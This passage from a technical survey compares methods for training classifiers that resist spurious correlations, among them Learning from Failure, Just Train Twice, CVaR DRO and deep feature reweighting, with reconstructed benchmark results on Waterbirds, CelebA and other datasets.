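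GCE was essential. With 99% of the coloured digits following the correlation, the full method scored 74.0%, but training the biased network with ordinary cross-entropy instead reduced this to 49.9%, no better than ERM. An ERM network gets about half of the counterexamples right, so its losses don't separate them well from the other examples, while the GCE network was close to guessing on them. The weighting also mattered, since using the biased network to mask the second network's predictions, rather than to weight examples, gave 52.4%.

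### Results at extreme correlations

Nam and colleagues ran controlled experiments in which from 95% to 99.5% of training examples follow the spurious correlation. The evaluation sets contain every combination of label and spurious attribute equally often, so the score is accuracy averaged over groups, not worst-group accuracy. Each figure is the mean of three runs.

| Training set | Share following the correlation | ERM | LfF | Group DRO |
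|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 95% | 77.6% | 85.4% | 84.5% |
| Colored MNIST | 98% | 62.3% | 80.5% | 76.3% |
| Colored MNIST | 99% | 50.3% | 74.0% | 71.3% |
| Colored MNIST | 99.5% | 35.3% | 63.4% | 59.7% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 95% | 45.2% | 60.0% | 53.2% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 98% | 30.2% | 49.4% | 40.2% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 99% | 22.7% | 41.4% | 32.1% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 99.5% | 17.9% | 31.7% | 29.3% |

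LfF beat group DRO in 11 of 12 settings, counting a second version of Corrupted CIFAR-10 with other corruptions, even though group DRO had the group labels. Three features of the comparison make this less surprising. Ten digits and ten colours make 90 minority groups, and when 99.5% of the images are bias-aligned, those groups share 300 images, or about three each. Group DRO also optimises worst-group performance, while the score is an average. Finally, group DRO usually needs a strong penalty or early stopping, and Nam and colleagues describe using neither with it.

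The CelebA results are also averages over groups. For blond men and non-blond women, the two groups that break the correlation, mean accuracy was 52.5% with ERM, 81.2% with LfF and 83.4% with group DRO. When the label was heavy make-up instead of hair colour, the corresponding figures were 33.8%, 45.5% and 50.2%.

Nam and colleagues also built a dataset, Biased Action Recognition (BAR), with 1,941 training and 654 evaluation photographs of six actions. The training images show each action in its typical place, such as climbing on a rock wall, and the evaluation images show it elsewhere. LfF scored 63.0%, ERM 51.9%, and ReBias, a method that captures texture bias with a small-capacity network, 59.7%. BAR is an odd test for LfF because its training set was meant to contain no counterexamples. They attribute the gain to the extra weight LfF puts on hard examples.

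A later test did not reproduce that gain. Lee, Park and colleagues (2022) trained both methods on versions of BAR with 1% and 5% counterexamples in *Revisiting the Importance of Amplifying Bias for Debiasing*. LfF scored 70.2% and 83.0%, against 70.6% and 82.5% for ERM.

### Lower scores on Waterbirds and CelebA

Liu and colleagues ran the released LfF code on the usual benchmarks, with pretrained networks and with $q$ tuned for worst-group accuracy on validation data. (Tuned for average accuracy, it did worse than ERM.)

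| Benchmark | Chosen $q$ | Worst group, ERM | Worst group, LfF | Average, ERM | Average, LfF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.5 | 72.6% | 78.0% | 97.3% | 91.2% |
| CelebA | 0.5 | 47.2% | 77.2% | 95.6% | 85.1% |
| MultiNLI | 0.1 | 67.9% | 70.2% | 82.4% | 80.8% |
| CivilComments | 0.00001 | 57.4% | 58.8% | 92.6% | 92.5% |

The 77.2% on CelebA is consistent with the original result, a mean of 81.2% over two groups, because the worse group's accuracy cannot exceed the mean. Compared with ERM, 54 more of the 180 blond men in the test set are classified correctly. On Waterbirds, the gain is only about 35 of 642 images, or 2.2 standard errors. On CivilComments, tuning brought $q$ so close to zero that the biased network was in effect an ordinary one, and that variant gave no improvement on coloured digits.

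Average accuracy falls by six points on Waterbirds and ten on CelebA, as one would expect if the second network can neglect examples the biased network has fitted.

LfF does very well at 99% but less well here, partly because the correlation is weaker. Lee and colleagues tested LfF on BFFHQ, a set of face photographs with age as the label and sex as the spurious attribute. LfF beat ERM by 9.6 points with 0.5% counterexamples, by 8.3 points with 1% and by 4.1 points with 2%. With 5%, the proportion in Waterbirds, LfF was 3.1 points behind. This pattern doesn't hold on every dataset. On photographs of dogs and cats with fur colour as the spurious attribute, LfF still led by 14.4 points with 5% counterexamples.

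Pretraining may matter too. The networks for the coloured digits and Corrupted CIFAR-10 started from random parameters. A network pretrained on ImageNet may learn the bird in Waterbirds nearly as easily as the background, and GCE would then amplify both.

CelebA departs from LfF's assumptions in another way, which a measure from Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Debiasing*, makes visible. For each value $a$ of the spurious attribute, they compute how far it shifts the distribution of labels:

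$$\rho_a = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(y)\,\|\,P(y \mid a)\big)$$

They call this the magnitude of the bias, and the bias's prevalence is the share of examples whose value of $a$ has a magnitude above some threshold. On Colored MNIST at 99%, every colour has a magnitude of about 3.8, partly because there are ten classes. The Waterbirds counts give a magnitude of 0.96 for water and 0.43 for land. On CelebA, it is 0.18 for men and 0.03 for women. With a threshold of 0.1, prevalence is 100% on the first two datasets and 42% on CelebA.

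Most of CelebA therefore shows hardly any correlation between sex and hair colour. Non-blond women are technically exceptions to it, but they are the largest group in the training set. A network that learns the most common pattern will lean towards predicting "non-blond" for everyone and have a high loss on blond people of both sexes. LfF would then act mostly as class balancing, which still helps blond men.

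Kuang and colleagues argue that low prevalence is normal outside benchmarks. They put it at 8% for sex and skateboards in COCO, a collection of web photographs, and at 15% for race and risk level in COMPAS, a dataset of predictions about reoffending. They found that LfF and similar methods failed when prevalence was this low.

### When the biased network learns too much

The biased network is trained on the counterexamples too, so it learns some of the core feature. Lee and colleagues compared LfF's biased network, which is trained with GCE, to one trained on the true labels of the spurious attribute. LfF's network was more accurate on data without the correlation, so it had learned part of the core feature. The example weights computed from it separated the counterexamples less well, and the second network was less accurate.

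They then used the true group labels to remove counterexamples from the biased network's training set, while the second network kept all the data. On BFFHQ, the second network's accuracy rose from 62.1% when the biased network trained on all the counterexamples to 74.0% when it trained on 60% of them and 79.4% when it trained on 20%. Accuracy followed the same pattern on the coloured digits and the dogs and cats. When they also removed 80% of the examples that follow the correlation, BFFHQ accuracy fell to 69.1%, so a crude filter can undo most of the gain if it discards too many of those examples as well.

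Their practical version, BiasEnsemble, filters the data without group labels. It trains five networks with GCE for 1,000 steps each, keeps only the examples whose labels get a probability of at least 0.99 from three or more of them, and trains the biased network on those. With 1% counterexamples, this raised LfF from 76.8% to 81.2% on Colored MNIST, from 69.2% to 75.1% on BFFHQ and from 71.7% to 81.5% on the dogs and cats. On real photographs, the filter still let through many counterexamples, 24% of them on BFFHQ and 51% on BAR. All these accuracies are somewhat inflated, because Lee and colleagues report the best test accuracy reached during each run.

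If training continues long enough, the biased network may memorise the counterexamples. Their loss then falls to the level of the other examples, and the weights no longer distinguish them, as in the last row of the table of weights. *Looking at Model Debiasing through the Lens of Anomaly Detection* (2024) keeps GCE to delay memorisation, but looks for counterexamples as outliers among the network's features.

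Ciranni, Pastore and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusing DeBias*, train the biased network only on generated images, so it can't memorise real counterexamples. They produce these images for each class with a diffusion model, a type of image generator, trained on the biased data. They argue that when at least 95% of a class follows the correlation, nearly all of its generated images will too. The biased network then scores the real images, either to supply losses for a method like LfF or to sort the images into groups for group DRO.

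Ciranni and colleagues report better results than earlier methods on four benchmarks. But their approach still assumes a very strong correlation. If counterexamples were as common as in CelebA, nothing would lead the generator to leave them out.

Other successors try to give the second network more counterexamples. *Revisiting the Dataset Bias Problem from a Statistical Perspective* (2024) lists several, including one that swaps the spurious features of two examples and one that blends pairs of images with the same label but very different features. This doesn't always help. In Lee and colleagues' comparison at 1%, the feature-swapping method did better than LfF on Colored MNIST (80.0% against 76.8%) but worse on BFFHQ (66.0% against 69.2%).

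### Mislabelled examples and instability

LfF cannot distinguish counterexamples from mislabelled examples. GCE was invented for noisy labels. It lets a network fit the clean examples and leave the mislabelled ones with a high loss, which LfF turns into a high weight. If both networks give a wrong label a probability of 0.05, the example's weight is 0.50, against 0.19 for a typical correct example, and it rises towards 1 as the second network memorises the wrong label. On Colored MNIST at 99.5%, a labelling error rate of 0.5% would produce as many wrong labels as there are counterexamples. This weakness follows from the weight formula, and the experiments above don't measure how much it reduces accuracy.

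Liu and colleagues also object that updating the two networks in alternation tends to destabilise training, and their own method fixes the set of upweighted examples in advance. In LfF, however, the biased network's loss doesn't depend on the second network, so the two can't drive each other into oscillation. The example weights used to train the second network do still change whenever either network's loss changes.

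LfF's results vary between runs. Over five runs at 1%, Lee and colleagues found a standard deviation of 4.6 points on both Colored MNIST and the dogs and cats dataset. With BiasEnsemble it fell to 0.7 and 1.1 points, even though the two networks still trained side by side. Most of the instability on those two datasets therefore seems to come from how well the biased network captures the bias, not from the alternating updates. On BFFHQ and BAR, the spread was already smaller, and BiasEnsemble did not reduce it.

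## Just Train Twice: upweighting a first model's errors

Just Train Twice (JTT) also uses one network's mistakes to train another, but it trains them one after the other. The first is an ordinary ERM network that stops training early. Because ERM fits the majority groups first, this network's mistakes should include many more minority-group examples than a random sample would.

### The procedure and its results

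JTT has four steps:

1. Train a network on the training set with ERM for $T$ epochs.
2. Run it on the same training set and collect the examples it misclassifies. These form the error set $E$.
3. Build an enlarged training set that contains each example in $E$ $\lambda_{\text{up}}$ times and every other example once.
4. Train a new network on the enlarged set with ERM, and discard the first one.

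The final network therefore minimises

$$\lambda_{\text{up}} \sum_{i \in E} \ell_i(\theta) \;+\; \sum_{i \notin E} \ell_i(\theta)$$

With $\lambda_{\text{up}} = 1$, the second training is plain ERM. The example weights stay fixed throughout, so Nguyen and colleagues are wrong to summarise JTT as group DRO on inferred group labels, which would adjust the weights to the losses.

Liu and colleagues tested JTT on four benchmarks, tuning $T$ and $\lambda_{\text{up}}$ on group-labelled validation data. The last column gives JTT's gain over ERM as a share of group DRO's gain.

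| Benchmark | Worst group, ERM | Worst group, JTT | Worst group, group DRO | Average, ERM | Average, JTT | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 86.7% | 91.4% | 97.3% | 93.3% | 75% |
| CelebA | 47.2% | 81.1% | 88.9% | 95.6% | 88.0% | 81% |
| MultiNLI | 67.9% | 72.6% | 77.7% | 82.4% | 78.6% | 48% |
| CivilComments | 57.4% | 69.3% | 69.9% | 92.6% | 91.1% | 95% |

JTT closes three quarters of the gap on average, with results ranging from about half to nearly all of it. The gains on the image benchmarks are much larger than sampling error. On CelebA, for example, JTT classifies 61 more of the 180 blond men correctly. The CivilComments result is less impressive than it looks, because balancing the labels alone does about as well as group DRO there, as Liu and colleagues note.

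### When to stop the first network

If the first network trains for too long, the minority examples drop out of the error set. Once the network fits every training image, the error set is empty, so the enlarged training set is the same as the original and JTT simply runs ERM twice.

Stopping too early causes the opposite problem. A network that has barely trained might output "landbird" for every image, because 77% of the training images show landbirds. Its error set would then be all 1,113 waterbirds, 1,057 of which are on water. With $\lambda_{\text{up}} = 100$, waterbirds on water would make up 92% of the enlarged set, and the final network could classify 97% of it correctly by always predicting "waterbird".

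On Waterbirds, Liu and colleagues varied $T$ from 20 to 100 epochs. Worst-group accuracy was high between 40 and 60 epochs and dropped on either side. Sixty epochs is long for early stopping, but the first network uses the same settings as the final one, which on Waterbirds are a weight penalty of 1.0 and a very low learning rate. On CelebA, which has 34 times as many images, the best $T$ was one epoch.

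The next table describes the error sets. Recall is the share of the worst group's training examples that are in the error set, and precision is the share of the error set that belongs to the worst group. The last column can be calculated from recall, precision and the worst group's share of the training data.

| Benchmark | $T$ (epochs) | $\lambda_{\text{up}}$ | Recall | Precision | Error set as a share of the training set |
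|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60 | 100 | 87.5% | 19.1% | 5% |
| CelebA | 1 | 50 | 94.7% | 9.4% | 9% |
| MultiNLI | 2 | 6 | 67.1% | 2.2% | about 30% |
| CivilComments | 2 | 6 | 96.9% | 7.8% | about 11% |

On MultiNLI, the first network gets nearly a third of the sentence pairs wrong, mostly for reasons unrelated to negation words. Repeating all the misclassified pairs six times raises the worst group's share of the training data only from 1.0% to about 1.7%, whereas on Waterbirds JTT raises it from 1.2% to 16%. This is probably a large part of why JTT closes only half the gap on MultiNLI.

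CivilComments comes close to the barely trained case. Toxic comments are about 8.5 times as common in the error set as in the training data, a ratio that is almost the same for all eight identities. Together with the 96.9% recall, this implies that the first network misclassified nearly every toxic comment that mentions any of the eight identities. It misclassified only about 1% of the non-toxic ones. The network had learned to predict "non-toxic", so upweighting its errors just balanced the classes.

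### Reconstructing the Waterbirds error set

Liu and colleagues don't list the images in the Waterbirds error set, but their published figures show how many come from each group. A recall of 87.5% means 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land are in the set. If those 49 make up 19.1% of it, the set has about 257 images.

For the other groups, Just Train Twice reports enrichment, a group's share of the error set divided by its share of the training set. It is 6.97 for landbirds on water, 2.40 for waterbirds on water and 0.02 for landbirds on land. These values evidently come from rounded percentages, since 19.1/1.2 gives the reported 15.92 for waterbirds on land, while the exact counts give 16.3. The whole-number counts that fit are 68, 136 and 4, which add up to 257 with the 49 waterbirds on land.

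With $\lambda_{\text{up}} = 100$, the groups change as follows:

| Group | Training images | In the error set | Copies in the enlarged set | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 4 | 3,894 | 73.0% | 12.9% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 68 | 6,916 | 3.8% | 22.9% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 49 | 4,907 | 1.2% | 16.2% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 136 | 14,521 | 22.0% | 48.0% |
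| **Total** | 4,795 | 257 | 30,238 | 100% | 100% |

A rule that uses only the background is right on 95.0% of the original training images but only 60.9% of the enlarged set. In the original data, 85% of the images with a water background show a waterbird, compared with 1.6% of those with a land background. In the enlarged set, the figures are 68% and 56%. Waterbirds are now the majority on both backgrounds, so the best guess is a waterbird whatever the background.

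JTT also raises the share of waterbirds from 23% of the images to 64%, overshooting an even class balance. More than half of the error set is waterbirds on water, where the spurious correlation holds. The first network misclassifies them because waterbirds are rare in the training data, whatever their background.

The enlarged set also makes training slower. One epoch covers 30,238 images, about six times as many as before.

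### What the error set has to contain

Liu and colleagues' experiments suggest that a more accurate error set wouldn't improve JTT, even though most of the set isn't minority examples. They used the true group labels to upweight only the groups that break the correlation, which is what JTT would do if its first network relied only on the spurious attribute. Worst-group accuracy was 75.9% on Waterbirds and 57.2% on CelebA, well below JTT's 86.7% and 81.1%.

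The CelebA result is easy to explain because the upweighted groups include non-blond women, already the largest group. JTT's error set has about 14,000 images, three quarters of them of blond women. Upweighting raises the share of blond people in the training data from 15% to about 72%, and that of blond men from 0.9% to about 8%. Much of the benefit must come from this change in class balance.

On Waterbirds, Liu and colleagues removed the waterbirds on water from the error set, and worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7%. They attribute the drop to the loss of class balance, but the reconstructed counts suggest another cause. Without those 136 images, only 13% of the images with water backgrounds in the enlarged set would show waterbirds, compared with 56% of those with land backgrounds, so the background would again predict the label, but in reverse. A smaller $\lambda_{\text{up}}$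 might have avoided this. Liu and colleagues acknowledge the problem for a similar experiment, in which they kept the $\lambda_{\text{up}}$ they had tuned for the full error set.

Which images represent each group seems to matter little. Swapping every image in the error set for a random one from the same group gave an accuracy of 86%, a difference of four or five test images. This is a weak test for waterbirds on land, because the error set already contains 49 of the 56 images in that group.

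They also replaced the 140 error-set images whose background matches the bird with random images that also have matching backgrounds, and accuracy fell substantially. This need not contradict the result of the within-group swap, because this replacement, unlike the swap, changed the balance of the groups. About 108 of the 140 replacements would be landbirds on land, compared with four in the original error set.

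### Recomputing the error set, and CVaR DRO

JTT identifies the error set once, before the final network starts training. Liu and colleagues also tried replacing it every $K$ epochs with the final network's current errors, retuning the other settings for each $K$. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 88.6% with $K = 50$, 86.8% with 30, 72.1% with 20 and 77.1% with 10.

Updating the error set every 50 epochs did no worse than keeping it fixed, and only frequent updates did harm. Just Train Twice therefore goes too far in concluding that keeping the set fixed appears to be critical. Frequent updates probably hurt because the final network soon learns the images repeated 100 times per epoch. Those images then leave the error set and lose 99% of their weight, so the network can start getting them wrong again.

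An older method takes frequent updates to the extreme. It is a form of distributionally robust optimisation that minimises the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss over the fraction $\alpha$ of training examples with the highest loss:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(\theta) = \max_{q} \sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i\, \ell_i(\theta) \qquad \text{with} \quad 0 \le q_i \le \frac{1}{\alpha n}, \quad \sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i = 1$$

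No example can have more than $1/(\alpha n)$ of the weight, so the weighted loss is highest when the weight is spread evenly over the $\alpha n$ examples with the highest loss and the rest get none. CVaR DRO is appealing because its guarantee needs no group labels. If every group makes up at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the training data, no group's average training loss can exceed the CVaR.

The guarantee helps little in practice, except on CelebA. CVaR DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 75.9% on Waterbirds, 64.4% on CelebA, 68.0% on MultiNLI and 60.5% on CivilComments. It beat ERM by 17 points on CelebA and by about three or less on the other benchmarks. A rerun in *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) gave 73.1 ± 7.1% on Waterbirds.

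To find out why, Liu and colleagues tracked which examples CVaR DRO was upweighting. On Waterbirds the best $\alpha$ was 0.2, so the method trained on the 959 images with the highest loss. At times this set contained only 20% of the waterbirds on land, while JTT's fixed error set contains 87.5% of them. The paper reports that waterbirds on land made up between 1% and 10% of the high-loss set, but the training set has only 56 of them, so their share could not exceed 5.8%. On MultiNLI, the worst group's weight declined steadily during training.

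On CelebA the best $\alpha$ was 0.00852, which equals the share of blond men in the training data. An ideal selection would have been all 1,387 blond men, but the selected set included only 13% of them, and the rest of the set was other people with high losses. CVaR bounds the average loss on every subset of that size, including subsets unrelated to the spurious attribute, and the method puts most of its weight on those.

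### Mislabelled examples

A wrong label also produces a high loss, so JTT shares Learning from Failure's weakness and may suffer from it more. Early stopping keeps the first network from memorising the minority examples, but also from memorising wrong labels. If 1% of the Waterbirds training labels were wrong and the first network predicted the true class of those images, the error set would gain about 48 mislabelled images, as many as it has waterbirds on land. The final network would train on each mislabelled image 100 times per epoch.

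The closest experiment adds noise to the first network's predictions instead of the labels. In *Correct-N-Contrast*, Zhang, Sohoni and colleagues (2022) used coloured digits in five classes, with 99.5% of the images following the correlation between colour and class. They started from a perfect error set, based on the true colours, then replaced a share of the colours at random. JTT's worst-group accuracy fell from 78.4% with no colours replaced to 70.2% with 1% replaced, 53.8% with 10% and 43.6% with 25%.

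Wrongly flagging even 1% of examples does damage because counterexamples make up only 0.5% of these images, so the wrongly flagged examples outnumber them. Wrong class labels should do more harm, since a wrongly flagged example still has a correct label.

### Three other ways to use a first network

Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (EIIL), also start from an ERM network, but they use it to split the training set into two groups and then run group DRO on them. They choose the split that makes the network as poorly calibrated as possible within each group. If the network relies only on the background, this split puts the images whose background matches the bird in one group and the rest in the other. On Waterbirds, EIIL reached a worst-group accuracy of 78.7%, against 60.3% for ERM. Zhang and colleagues got 77.2% on Waterbirds and 81.7% on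 CelebA in their own runs of EIIL. As with JTT, stopping the first network's training early worked better on Waterbirds. But on coloured digits where shape predicted the label better than colour did, ERM learned the shape and did well, while EIIL inferred useless groups and failed.

Correct-n-Contrast keeps JTT's first stage but changes how the final network learns. For each training image, Zhang and colleagues pick a set of images of the same class for which the first network made a different prediction, and train the final network to give them features similar to that image's. They also pick a set of images of other classes for which the first network made the same prediction, and train the final network to move their features away from that image's. If the first network classified a waterbird on land as a landbird, the first set should contain waterbirds on water and the second should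 contain landbirds on land. The final network also minimises the usual classification loss.

Correct-n-Contrast scored 88.5% on Waterbirds and 88.8% on CelebA, compared with 83.8% and 81.5% for JTT in the same experiments. The choice of pairs matters, since choosing them by class alone gave 62.3% on Waterbirds, no better than ERM. Correct-n-Contrast was also less sensitive than JTT to noise in the first network's predictions, though its accuracy still fell from 80.6% to 53.2% with 25% noise. On CivilComments it did no better than JTT on the worst group, and its average accuracy was nine points lower. A follow-up paper, *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness* (Zhang and Ré, 2022), avoids training a second full network by applying the same idea to a small add-on network that takes the fixed outputs of a large pretrained model. It reaches similar accuracy on Waterbirds and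 CelebA with at most 1% of the trainable parameters.

*Spread Spurious Attribute* (Nam, Kim and colleagues, 2022) trains on the group-labelled validation set, which JTT uses only for tuning. A network learns from that set to predict the spurious attribute, such as the background. It also trains on its own confident predictions for the unlabelled training images, with a separate confidence threshold for each group so that the large groups don't dominate. The predicted attributes then serve as group labels for group DRO. Worst-group accuracy was 89.0% on Waterbirds and 89.8% on CelebA, similar to the paper's results for group DRO with true labels (89.2% and 88.5%). On MultiNLI it was 76.6%, four points above JTT, because predicting the attribute directly avoids the overly large error set that limits JTT there. With only 5% of the validation labels, including eight labelled blond men, the method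 still reached 86.7% on CelebA.

### Methods from 2026

Recent work addresses JTT's dependence on the stopping time. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, looks for minority examples after training has finished, when the network classifies every training example correctly and JTT's error set would be empty. The idea is that a network classifies majority examples by a shared rule but fits each minority example individually, which makes its predictions on minority examples fragile. Kumar applies a fixed perturbation to every training input and flags the examples whose predicted class changes. This requires two passes through the network per example and no group labels at any stage.

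Rebalancing the training data with the flagged examples raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when Kumar used the true groups. JTT's published score is higher, but choosing $T$ required group-labelled validation data. Networks also fit mislabelled examples individually, so the perturbation test would probably flag those too.

*Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* (2026) reports the highest recent scores without training group labels, 90.8% on Waterbirds and 91.8% on CelebA. It keeps a pretrained vision transformer (ViT-B/16) fixed and trains only a small classifier and some extra inputs to each layer, about 94,000 parameters in total. The other scores for these benchmarks in this section mostly come from a fine-tuned ResNet-50, so part of the difference may be due to the pretrained network. The lead over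 Correct-n-Contrast on CelebA is also small, equivalent to classifying about five more images of blond men correctly.

JTT's 2021 scores are still a common reference point. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) compares them with a method that corrects a trained network as it makes each prediction, without group labels or retraining. This method raised worst-group accuracy from 45.9% to 63.8% on Waterbirds, using a smaller network than JTT's, and from 43.4% to 53.8% on CelebA.

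## Deep feature reweighting: retraining only the last layer

Deep feature reweighting (DFR) replaces only the last layer of a trained network, whereas Just Train Twice trains a second network from scratch. In a ResNet-50, the earlier layers turn an image into 2,048 numbers, called features, and the last layer computes each class's score as a weighted sum of them. Kirichenko and colleagues argue that a network trained with ERM on Waterbirds has features for both the bird and the background, and that it fails on the minority groups because the last layer gives the background features too much weight. If so, fitting new last-layer weights on data in which the background carries no information about the label should be enough to correct this.

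### The recipe

1. Train a network on the training set with ERM, without group labels or early stopping.
2. Run it on a held-out set that has group labels, usually the benchmark's validation set, and save each image's features. Rescale every feature to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
3. Keep all the images of the smallest group and draw the same number at random from each of the other groups.
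4. Fit a logistic regression that predicts the class from the features of these images, with an $\ell_1$ penalty on the weights.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for ten random subsets, and use the average of the ten sets of weights as the new last layer.

For two classes, with labels $y_i$ of $-1$ and $+1$, step 4 solves

$$\min_{w,\,b}\;\; \|w\|_1 \;+\; C\sum_{i\in B}\ln\!\big(1+e^{-y_i(w^\top z_i+b)}\big), \qquad \|w\|_1=\sum_{j=1}^{2048}|w_j|$$

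Here $B$ is the balanced subset, $z_i$ is the feature vector of image $i$, and $w$ and $b$ are the new weights and intercept. The constant $C$ is the only setting to tune, and a smaller $C$ means a stronger penalty. To choose $C$, Kirichenko and colleagues split the validation set in half, fit the last layer on one half with seven values of $C$ from 0.01 to 1, and keep the value with the best worst-group accuracy on the other half. They then refit the layer on the whole validation set.

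The penalty matters because the subsets are small. The smallest validation group has 133 images on Waterbirds and 182 on CelebA, so a balanced subset has 532 and 728 images respectively, or about half that during tuning. With 2,048 features, a linear classifier can usually fit any labelling of so few images, even using features unrelated to birds or hair.

An $\ell_1$ penalty removes most of those features. The penalty grows at the same rate however small a weight is, so a weight stays at exactly zero unless moving it away from zero reduces the loss faster than the penalty grows. A squared penalty grows very slowly near zero, so nearly all the features stay in use.

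Without the $\ell_1$ penalty, worst-group accuracy fell from 92.9% to 87.7% on Waterbirds and from 88.3% to 86.0% on CelebA, a difference of about 33 test images on Waterbirds but only four on CelebA. Sparse weights may not be essential, though. In *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023) reached 92.4% on Waterbirds and 87.0% on CelebA with a version of DFR that used a fixed squared penalty and ordinary mini-batch training.

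Averaging lets DFR use more of the large groups. Each subset contains 2% of the non-blond women in CelebA's validation set, but ten subsets together contain about 19% of them. For a linear classifier, averaging the weights gives the same scores as averaging the outputs. On CelebA, a single fit had a worst-group accuracy of 85% and the average of three had 88.6%, which means about six more of the 180 blond men were classified correctly. Averaging more fits added little.

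### Results

| Benchmark | Worst group, ERM | Worst group, DFR | Worst group, group DRO | Average, ERM | Average, DFR | Average, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% | 98.1% | 94.2% | 93.5% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% | 95.3% | 91.3% | 92.9% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% | 81.4% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% | 92.1% | 87.2% | 88.9% |

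The ERM and DFR columns describe the same networks before and after retraining. On CelebA, the new last layer classifies about 75 more of the 180 blond men correctly. The price is about four points of average accuracy on each image benchmark. (One table in the appendix gives DFR's average on CelebA as 89.6%, but the main results and two other tables have 91.3%.)

DFR's scores on the two image benchmarks, Waterbirds and CelebA, are within sampling error of group DRO's. DFR fits its last layer on validation data that group DRO uses only for tuning. This favours DFR on Waterbirds but not on CelebA, where DFR fits the last layer with 182 images of blond men, while group DRO trains on 1,387.

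### Why the retraining data must be new

Kirichenko and colleagues also ran DFR with the data that group DRO uses, taking the balanced subsets from the training set and keeping the validation set for tuning. In another variant, they trained the network without the minority groups, then included those groups when retraining the last layer.

| Data for training the network | Data for the last layer | Worst group, Waterbirds | Worst group, CelebA |
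|---|---|---|---|
| Training set | Validation set | 92.9% | 88.3% |
| Training set | Training set | 90.2% | 80.7% |
| Training set without minority groups | Training set | 89.9% | 89.0% |

On CelebA, reusing the training set to retrain the last layer lowered worst-group accuracy by 7.6 points, even though a balanced subset of it has 5,548 images instead of 728. Accuracy returned to 89.0% when the network had first been trained without any blond men. The drop therefore seems to come from reusing the same blond men.

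A network that fits every training image has memorised some of them, and memorising an image changes its features. A blond man in the training set may have features that clearly mark him as blond only because the network was trained on that photograph. A last layer fitted to such features relies on a separation between the classes that is weaker or absent for new images. Kirichenko and colleagues plotted the Waterbirds features along their two main directions of variation. The minority groups' test features lay in the same region as their validation features, but in a different region from their training features.

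The Waterbirds scores are weaker evidence for this account. Removing the minority groups from the first stage made no difference on Waterbirds, although a table caption in the paper reports an improvement on every dataset. A balanced subset of the Waterbirds training set also has only 224 images, less than half as many as a balanced subset of the validation set. That difference could explain most of the 2.7 points lost by reusing training data.

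Other versions of last-layer retraining lose more accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues applied group DRO to the last layer and reached a worst-group accuracy of about 90% on both image benchmarks when they held out 30% of the training set for this step. When they reused the network's training data instead, they reached only 75.2% on Waterbirds and 69.2% on CelebA. They point out that memorised examples also have a loss close to zero, so the gradients from these examples contain little information.

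### Changing the layers, the network or the sampling

Retraining more of the network doesn't help. With balanced validation data, Kirichenko and colleagues got the following worst-group accuracies when they reset part of the network and trained it again:

| Part retrained | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 93.1% | 88.3% |
| Last two layers | 93.1% | 87.2% |
| Last block | 90.7% | 83.0% |
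| Whole network | 35.6% | 77.8% |

The last row mainly shows that a few hundred images are too few to train a ResNet-50 from random parameters. In a fairer test, fine-tuning the whole ImageNet-pretrained network on the balanced validation images reached 89.3% on Waterbirds and 84.4% on CelebA, still below DFR.

DFR's worst-group accuracy also depends little on the original network's. Across eight combinations of learning rate, weight penalty, batch size and data augmentation on Waterbirds, ERM's worst-group accuracy ranged from 24.1% to 76.5%. DFR raised the lowest of these to 88.0% and the others to between 88.0% and 93.1%.

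The sources disagree about whether the last layer needs subsampled data. Kirichenko and colleagues also retrained it on the full validation set, drawing each group with equal probability. This reached 67.7% on CelebA, about 20 points below DFR, and they conclude that subsampling is important. LaBonte and colleagues compared the two forms of balancing with the same training procedure and found almost no difference on CelebA (87.0% with equal-probability sampling and 88.1% with a balanced subset). Kirichenko and colleagues had also switched from penalised logistic regression with averaging to ten epochs of gradient descent at a high initial learning rate, which is the more likely cause of their 20-point gap.

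### Running time

Once the features are on disk, fitting the last layer is a small logistic regression. Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, report that it takes less than a minute on standard hardware. Including feature extraction, their variant of last-layer retraining added 6% to ERM's training time on average, compared with 205% for Just Train Twice and 550% for Correct-n-Contrast.

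The difference grows during tuning. Trying 20 penalties with DFR means training one network and fitting 20 small regressions, while trying 20 settings of group DRO means training 20 networks.

### Backgrounds and textures on ImageNet

The same procedure can change which features a general-purpose classifier relies on, if suitable retraining data exist. It needs no group labels when the spurious correlation does not hold in the retraining images.

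Kirichenko and colleagues took a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and trained two versions of its last layer on ImageNet-9, a version of the dataset with nine broad classes. One used the original images, and the other used images with each object on a randomly chosen background. When they changed the backgrounds of the test images, the prediction stayed the same for 87.5% of images with the layer trained on original images and 92.4% with the layer trained on random backgrounds. On images with mismatched backgrounds, the share of predictions that named the background's class instead of the object's fell only from 14.8% to 11.2%.

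The texture experiment used test images in which the shape belongs to one class and the texture to another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Shape bias is the share of decisions that follow the shape. The retraining data was Stylized ImageNet, which replaces each image's texture with that of a painting.

| Training | Shape bias | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Whole network, ImageNet | 21.4% | 76.0% |
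| Last layer only, Stylized ImageNet | 34.0% | 65.1% |
| Last layer only, both datasets | 30.6% | 74.5% |
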